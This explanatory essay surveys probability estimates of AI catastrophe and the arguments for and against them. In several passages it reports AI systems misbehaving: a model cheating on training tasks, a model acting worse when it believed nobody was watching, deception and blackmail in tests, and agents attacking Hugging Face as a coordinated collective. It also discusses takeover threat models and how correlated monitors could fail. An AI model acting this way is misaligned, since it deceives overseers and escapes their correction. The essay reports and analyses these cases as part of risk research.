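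Concern that people will use AI to take over has become common among AI safety specialists. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees where the community should put more effort. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, 43 wanted more resources for preventing this kind of takeover. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about where additional effort would be most useful, so the answers don't show which danger respondents thought more likely.

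Loss of control could also be gradual. Grey and Segerie describe people relying on AI for more and more of their thinking and decisions until they can no longer do without it. This could happen without any single system or person behaving badly.

Carlsmith estimated only the risk from misaligned systems that seek power, and these routes add to it. They probably raise the chance of a global catastrophe more than the chance of extinction, because an attack could kill billions of people and still leave survivors in remote places.

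### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the misalignment argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the combined answers of superforecasters who reviewed his report in 2023 for Good Judgment, a forecasting company.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building AI with the three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
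| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
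| All six premises | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith gets his total by multiplying:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

He describes the numbers as subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The first two premises look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. Someone who sets both to 100% and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets a product of 9.9%, nearly double the original estimate, without being any more pessimistic about alignment or how well people will respond.

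The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that companies will have powerful AI systems, good reasons to build them and serious difficulty making them safe. Their answers to these first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their total is lower because they thought catastrophe much less likely to follow. If the three premises hold, Carlsmith's figures give about a one in four chance of existential catastrophe, and theirs give about one in 200.

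Most of that difference comes from premise 5. Carlsmith thought that a world in which misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) would be in serious trouble, though it might recover. The superforecasters thought people in that world would almost always keep control. They also gave premise 6 a probability of only 40%, while Carlsmith thought it nearly certain. Someone might doubt that premise because they expect AI systems to create a good future even after taking power from people.

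Their six answers multiply to 0.2%, less than the 1% they gave for all the premises together. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because combining people's answers to each premise before multiplying can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers first. In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The later deadline may explain why these multiply to 2.4% rather than 1%, but the way the questions divided up the problem may also have mattered.

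Carlsmith changed his mind only a little in response. The reviewers' written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the combined probability. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for about two decades, calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

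Carlsmith discusses two further problems. First, it is hard to fully imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. If premise 4 were true, for example, tests and warnings would already have failed badly, so premise 5 should seem more likely than it does today. Second, catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his figure is a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

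Carlsmith's main reply is that guessing the final probability directly has its own bias, since it hides how many things would have to go wrong. Some events do depend on a long series of conditions. He also rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and again as an argument that things will go well, and kept his answers consistent. He admits this is only a partial check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

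The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He says the premises describe how the world might fall into catastrophe, when they could describe how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can greatly change the estimate. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance, the risk is 12%. If survival requires six things to go right, each with a 70% chance, the risk is 88%.

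The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival, examining "survival stories" about how humanity might live through the arrival of very powerful AI. In one story, AI becomes extremely powerful but people align it with human values. They doubt this story partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones. But catastrophe requires every survival story to fail, so adding stories to the list lowers the estimated risk.

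The objection is right that the form of the question can bias an estimate, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low. To judge that, we would have to know whether people will be safe unless a series of things goes wrong, or only if a series of things goes right.

### The argument that disaster is the default

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that safety requires a series of successes that humanity is not close to achieving. The institute has studied the problem since long before current AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a summary of an interview with Soares, uses the phrase "death sentence". Because the claim is about what would happen if superintelligence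 were built this way, Yudkowsky and Soares can be almost certain of it and still hope that people will stop in time.

They start from the same problem with training as Carlsmith but draw a stronger conclusion. Developers create an AI system by training it, and can't look inside to check what it is aiming for. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared training with human evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sweet food helped their ancestors survive. People then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. An AI system's helpfulness could similarly come from drives that stop producing helpful behaviour once the system has more options.

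Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that very few of the goals a system might end up with would be best achieved in a world full of living, free people. In their view, a superintelligence with any other goal would use the land, energy and materials that people need, and would win if people resisted. They add that developers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do from others, because no one would survive it.

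Soares also reviewed Carlsmith's report. He gave an 85% chance that the relevant systems will arrive, a 95% chance that alignment is as hard as Carlsmith's third premise describes, and a 95% chance that existential catastrophe follows if it is. The product is about 77%, roughly fifteen times Carlsmith's original estimate. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings. He also thought few systems would be powerful enough to cause an alarming disaster but still weak enough for people to stop.

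In Yudkowsky's view, no single improvement would help much. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes this as the bottom of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and almost flat at that end. Suppose the odds of survival are one to 1,000, and each major improvement makes them ten times better. The first improvement raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, the second to 9% and the third to 50%. Two people could therefore agree on how much a safety measure improves the odds but disagree about whether it is worth much on its own, because one thinks the chance of survival is near the bottom of the curve and the other thinks it is near the middle.

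Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, objected to the 5% figure in an online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He pointed out that it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, when disaster looked to him like the natural result of the way the world was going.

The strongest part of the argument is that developers can verify little about a system's goals. The argument is weaker on the step from goals that differ somewhat from the intended ones to goals that leave no room for people. Unlike evolution, developers inspect their results and change course when something goes wrong, however imperfectly. The claim that there will be no chance to learn also depends on dangerous systems behaving well, or being too weak to do much harm, until nobody can stop them. If their abilities grow gradually and some of them fail early,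 developers will be able to learn from those failures.

### Who holds this view now

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could sign it. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes the statement in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

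In the February 2026 survey of summit attendees, the median of the 59 answers for the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

The question didn't mention AI, so the answers could include the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Like the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it combined extinction with disempowerment, and respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

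Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in this group's risk estimates.

The concern reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon was describing what other people believe to be possible, and he gave no probability. Anthropic's Hubinger backed him with a personal estimate, which The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes in full. Christiano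 and Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave estimates that month.

| Person | Outcome | Probability | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, September | AI kills everyone | None; says AI's builders believe it could happen | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% and 15% | One year and three years |
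| Nanda, September | Human extinction | At least 10% | None given |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | "More like" 10% than 1% | One year |

Hubinger added that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high".

In September, Christiano put the risk at 4% in the first year and 15% over three years, which means the annual risk rises to an average of about 6% in the second and third years. He offered the numbers to communicate his beliefs and did not claim they came from a precise or stable model. By November he sounded more worried, and he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. It is unclear how far his risk estimate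 moved, because 4% is already "more like" 10% than 1% by ratio.

Christiano's figures are for loss of control, not extinction, though he wrote that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a 35% to 40% chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He has separately estimated that a takeover, if it happens, has about a 25% chance of leading to literal human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two estimates gives about a 9% or 10% chance of extinction, close to the lower end of Hubinger's estimate but over a far longer period.

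Many people who work on AI disagree. The researcher Nathan Lambert responded to the September warnings in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks seriously.

### How far selection explains the high figures

A summit on existential security attracts people who already think existential risks are serious. That alone could produce a high median, even if nobody there knew anything that other researchers didn't. In the earlier example of five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median was 5%. If only the two most worried went to a conference, the median there would be 36%.

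The best available comparison is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who were not chosen for their concern about AI. The summit's median was five times the researchers' median of 5%, and its mean was about twice their mean of 16.2%. Selection probably explains much of this difference, though some may come from differences in wording or from the two years of rapid AI progress between the surveys. The concern also isn't confined to specialists, since the researchers' median matches Carlsmith's original figure.

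A critic of the summit survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views, which the critic said represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. This selection did not necessarily make the figures too high, since another critic's list of groups that might be missing included the circle around Yudkowsky and Soares, whose estimates are among the highest.

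Selection also affects the statements by company staff. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected Nanda's testimonial for a project meant to share such concerns with the public, so it had little reason to include researchers who aren't worried. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. If that is true in general, selecting a few worried speakers would hardly explain it. But it is one employee's impression, and nobody has published a survey of company staff that could confirm it.

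Selection can also work in the other direction, making staff less worried on average when worried people leave or refuse to join. Coxon, for example, left the industry and gave up his Anthropic shares two months before they were due to vest.

Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected" for being concerned about them, and that he is too. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult. But selection does not easily explain why his own estimate rose from 5% to more than 10% a year later, since he was already working on existential risk when he gave the first figure.

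## The case that the outcome will probably be good

People who expect human-level AI to turn out well think that its largest effects will be good, above all in medicine, and that people can keep the dangers under control. Two of the best-known forecasts of this kind come from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on AI for more than sixty years, and from Amodei, who puts the chance of things going very badly at 25% and so thinks they probably won't.

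### Kurzweil's forecast

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, meaning a judge couldn't tell their written conversation from a person's. He expected AGI by the same date, and described it on Science Friday as the point where "a computer can do anything a human can do". This definition is close to that of HLMI but has no limit on cost. He has kept to the 2029 date. On a podcast covered in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said many things in 2026 would resemble AGI, but people wouldn't be convinced that year.

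Kurzweil's boldest forecast is that people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. Suppose someone has 30 years left. If medical progress adds three months every year, that person lives another 40 years. If it adds nine months, they live another 120 years, and if it adds the full twelve, their remaining time never runs out, barring accidents. So medicine could fall a little short of Kurzweil's forecast and still extend lives enormously, though not indefinitely.

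He gave the date as 2029 to 2035 in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. In his latest book he wrote that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine have been less accurate than his forecasts about computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, points out that in 2009 he claimed technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which didn't happen. This difference fits the earlier point that software can improve much faster than anything that depends on slow experiments with living things.

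Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI by 2045 and expand their intelligence a millionfold, which he calls the singularity. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider replies in the same article that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be the one who started. If so, the merger would end the lives of the people it was meant to improve.

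Kurzweil called the threats of AI "real" in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but concluded that "we are not doomed to fail" in controlling them, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He was claiming that success is possible, which most people who worry about AI would also accept.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* explains in more detail how the benefits would come about in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. By powerful AI, he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His forecast is conditional, describing what the world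 might look like "if everything goes right".

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, doesn't expect such a system to transform the world overnight. Cells take days to grow, human trials take years, and biological data are often poor. He asks how much extra intelligence would help despite these limits, and his answer for biology has several steps:

- A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
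- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
- Most don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

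Amodei expects ten times the discoveries to bring ten times the progress because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. If these discoveries instead account for half of all progress, and the other half continues at its old pace, progress overall would be 5.5 times faster (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), and a century's worth would take about 18 years. That would still be extraordinary, but slower than he forecasts.

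Drug approval is another possible delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. At that pace, a treatment that AI invented three years after powerful AI arrived would not reach patients until year ten or eleven, outside his window. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He also wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once those simulations work.

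McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that Amodei's list of diseases includes nearly all infectious and inherited ones and most cancers. Amodei also expects cures for most mental illness. Coombes reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* that Amodei thinks medicine might achieve escape velocity once the human lifespan reaches 150, though there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

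He is less confident outside medicine. He is hopeful that poor countries could grow much faster, but thinks intelligence alone may not solve corruption and weak institutions. He finds no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He offers few clear answers about how people will earn a living once machines do everything better. A reader could accept his whole forecast for biology and still expect a bad century because of war or tyranny.

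He has kept to the medical forecast since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. The earliest date in his 2024 essay implied the same years. He has become more worried about the danger, though, and the September essay is mainly a call to slow down.

### Looking inside the machine

A good outcome also requires people to avoid the disasters described in the last section. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made one of the best-known cases that people can avoid them. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes the passage in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

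Belrose and Pope begin by comparing AI training with raising a child. Parents and teachers can only influence a child from outside, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. AI developers can read every number in a neural network, copy the network, and test each copy in a slightly different situation. When a copy makes a mistake, training directly adjusts the connections that contributed to it.

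Copies also make rare faults easier to find. If a system misbehaves at random in one situation in 1,000, 10,000 test runs will almost certainly reveal the fault. No employer could give a job candidate 10,000 trial days and erase the candidate's memory after each one. But a system that can tell tests from real use could pass all 10,000 and misbehave afterwards.

Looking inside the system might solve that problem, if developers could understand what they saw. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a "huge gap" between having a network's numbers and knowing what they do, and says research on closing it is too slow. Amodei is more hopeful. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that Anthropic can identify tens of millions of patterns inside its model Claude that match ideas people understand, and that it uses such methods to check new models before release.

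One of Anthropic's experiments supports both sides. Researchers changed a test model's internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse. The experiment would have been impossible on a person, and it revealed a problem that ordinary testing had missed. But it also showed that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on believing it was being watched.

### Values learned from human writing

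Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, which is full of judgements about what is kind, fair or cruel. Belrose and Pope argue that models therefore pick up human values early, before they can plan a deception. If so, later training only has to bring out those values.

Amodei similarly says that models inherit many humanlike characters, or "personas", from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal. This is one of his main reasons for rejecting the claim that training will inevitably produce a power-seeking machine. He says that claim assumes a system with one narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complex. Anthropic now trains Claude on a long document that describes the character it should have, and hoped that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never violate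 its spirit.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* points out that a model can know human values without adopting them. Human writing also contains plenty of villains, including many fictional AI systems that rebel against humanity, and Amodei worries that a model could take on one of those characters.

Something like this happened on a small scale in an Anthropic experiment with real training tasks. Claude was told not to cheat but was left ways to do so. It cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks. Claude had clearly absorbed a human idea of good character, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but that idea also caused the cheating to spread into worse behaviour.

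Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast quoted by Fortune that he gets nervous when he hears that people think it is safe to continue training because "their model is a nice guy". He also asks whose values a model should have when different parts of humanity disagree. The argument from human writing can't settle that question, because human writing contains the same disagreements.

The argument could also get weaker if future systems learn mostly by trial and error on long tasks, because the rewards may then shape their goals more than human writing does. But Belrose's case for control doesn't depend entirely on language models, since developers could adjust the connections of many other kinds of network in the same way.

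### Correcting faults one step at a time

Pope also says, in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, that many of the arguments people made before there was any real AI "turned out to be totally wrong", and he puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. On this view, developers will meet each new fault in a system only slightly more capable than the last. They can fix it while the damage is small, and use systems they already trust to help check new ones.

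A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose* points out that this would fail if AI systems made a treacherous turn once their tasks became extremely hard for humans to oversee. The commenter accepts there are reasonable hopes of aligning each generation with help from the one before, but says that a risk below 1% needs a concrete plan and an argument that the plan will work.

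The 1% figure requires the process to be very reliable. Suppose it has to work for ten generations of AI in a row, and any failure is fatal. To keep the total risk below 1%, each step would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time. At 99% per step, the total risk is almost 10%. The risk would be lower if most failures were recoverable, and whether they would be is probably the main point on which Pope and his critics disagree.

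The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the kind of early fault optimists expect, one that did little damage and that other companies could learn from. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment. Correcting faults as they appear works only if developers correct them faster than the systems improve.

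### AI systems that check one another

No single person can take over the world, partly because other people would resist. If thousands of AI systems exist, a dangerous one would similarly have to overcome many others of about the same ability. Companies could also use trusted systems to watch the rest.

Whether this works depends on how different the systems are. Suppose ten AI monitors each have a 50% chance of missing an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the chance is 50%, no better than with one monitor. Amodei himself raises the objection that AI systems could fail together, because companies use similar training methods and most systems may derive from a few base models. He adds that even a small number of misaligned systems could do great harm with weapons that favour the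 attacker.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents didn't restrain each other. Amodei says they acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. All of them came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence of what rival companies' systems would do. Amodei still expects AI to be one of the best defences against other AI, if its developers build it carefully.

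### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun, who does not worry about extinction, thinks fear of AI confuses intelligence with the desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have an urge to dominate because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI, which did not evolve, has no such instinct unless somebody builds one in. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* summarises their view that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself.

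LeCun told the Financial Times that intelligence has "nothing to do with a desire to dominate", according to Business Insider. He gave Albert Einstein as an example, and in The Decoder's *Apex species* he says that the cleverest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

He is right that being clever doesn't make anyone want power. But instrumental convergence requires only that power be useful for other goals. People clear the forests where chimpanzees live to get farmland or timber, without any urge to dominate chimpanzees. The worried researchers themselves rely on LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence supplies the means.

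LeCun could reply that a system built to obey people would have no long-term goals of its own. That reply depends on whether training can reliably produce such a system, and the evolution of human instincts isn't evidence about whether it can. Amodei doesn't think the evidence so far justifies assuming that it can, because companies try to train obedient systems and have still seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests.

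### The cost of delay

Tens of millions of people die every year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could cure. If powerful AI would bring those cures, every year of delay means more preventable deaths. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

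The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his early warnings about superintelligence, argues for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", not to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no benefit. Everyone alive today will die of ageing or disease unless medicine changes radically, so building superintelligence might lengthen their lives on average even if it is dangerous. Bostrom finds that this prospect often justifies accepting even a high risk of catastrophe, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off people favours moving sooner.

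In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The pause comes late so that developers can do safety work on the system they are about to use.

The conclusion depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are alive now. His *Astronomical waste* (2003) included the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare. On that view, safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would eliminate that whole future and a delay only a small part of it. In the online version of the newer paper, Bostrom emphasises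 that its analysis leaves out other important factors.

Even among people alive today, the case for haste is stronger for some than for others. An 85-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a serious risk for a chance of a cure, but a healthy child has far more to lose and less need to hurry. A surgeon also asks for the patient's consent, while a company that builds superintelligence would make the choice for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

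The argument also overstates the harm of delay if the same cures can be found in other ways. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has already advanced biology without being close to superintelligent. Faster drug approval would also save lives, and wouldn't require anyone to build a more dangerous system. The harm of delay is the loss of lives that only the more powerful AI could save, and nobody knows how many there are.

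### Optimism and indifference

Some optimists dismiss the danger. In an essay, the investment firm a16z says that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and that people own and control it like any other technology. LeCun told TIME that the idea of an existential risk is "preposterous".

Many of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expect a good outcome and still fear a bad one. In "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a 2025 issue of his newsletter (*Import AI 431*), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI systems to get much better and says that companies are growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Amodei thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad the effects of AI could be. In January 2026 he wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

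That condition means his optimism can't be a reason to relax. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If people skipped those precautions because of his forecast, they would make it less likely to come true.

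The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this good outcome more than he argues for it. The complaint is unfair when applied to the medical forecast, which Amodei supports in detail. It is fairer when applied to safety, because he gives reasons to think that people can make the risk very small but doesn't show how likely they are to do it.

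## The case that change will be slow and manageable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think very capable AI will take decades to change the world, whereas the cases for catastrophe and for a golden age of medicine both tend to assume a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

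Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can be important. It can also be unpredictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that "AI psychosis", a harm they link to flattering chatbots, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen.

Their forecast covers a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They also say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, so someone could accept the whole forecast and still worry about the more distant future.

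### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion happens as work, organisations and laws change in ways that allow a whole economy to benefit.

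Each stage has its own speed limit, and the early stages can't get far ahead of the later ones, because developers need to learn from real use. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but each round requires trials on real roads, and the process has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess.

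### Why adoption could take decades

A system that does well in tests can still do badly at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, and a lawyer's job includes much that no standardised test can measure. The health software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After a few such failures, a careful hospital will want a long record of success before it relies on the next tool.

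Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten or secret, so developers can't train a model on it. Other obstacles lie outside any single firm. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In competitive fields, higher output may bring little benefit. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to file twice as many documents, the court still settles one dispute.

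People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those were curious early users, and that the next 100 million apparently took about a year. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Their original essay, as quoted in Steve Newman's commentary *Lab vs. Life*, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

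These figures are good evidence about chatbots in 2024 and 2025 but weaker evidence about agents. Agents can work unattended for hours, so hours of human use no longer measure how much work AI does.

Radiology is a better long-run example. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect magazine. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

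### Could AI agents remove the bottlenecks?

Electricity was slow to pay off partly because people had to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI agent might be able to redesign an office itself. Newman suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to adapt the job. He adds that firms that adopt AI quickly could drive slower ones out of business. A sufficiently capable agent might be as easy to take on as a competent new employee, whom a company can hire without reorganising.

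In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) goes further and sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any human task, including managing other AI systems. A company could pay people to let it record them at work, then train the next model on the recordings. These would capture much of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an obstacle.

They answer that many limits on AI are outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A better drug-discovery model doesn't shorten a five-year trial, and a better legal model still has no licence to practise law. They also expect people to keep specifying and supervising AI's work, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

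Both sides are right about some of the delays. Suppose a hospital would normally need ten years to adopt a system: three to build the product, four to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and three to satisfy regulators. If agents cut the first two steps to a tenth of their length and regulators work at the same speed, adoption takes 3.7 years. That is still slow compared with the release of new models, but much less than "decades". The forecast of decades is therefore strongest where outside permission or physical construction takes up most of the time, and weakest in lightly regulated desk work.

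*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies, because slow adoption is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do nearly everything a person can.

### Intelligence without power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence, the ability to think, from power, the ability to make things happen. People today are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more control over their surroundings. The difference comes from tools, knowledge and institutions, so a very intelligent AI system that lacked these might have little power.

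They also doubt that intelligence would help as much as people fear. More calculation lets a machine far surpass any person at chess, but elections and other political events involve so much chance that, in their view, trained people already forecast them nearly as well as possible. They make the testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

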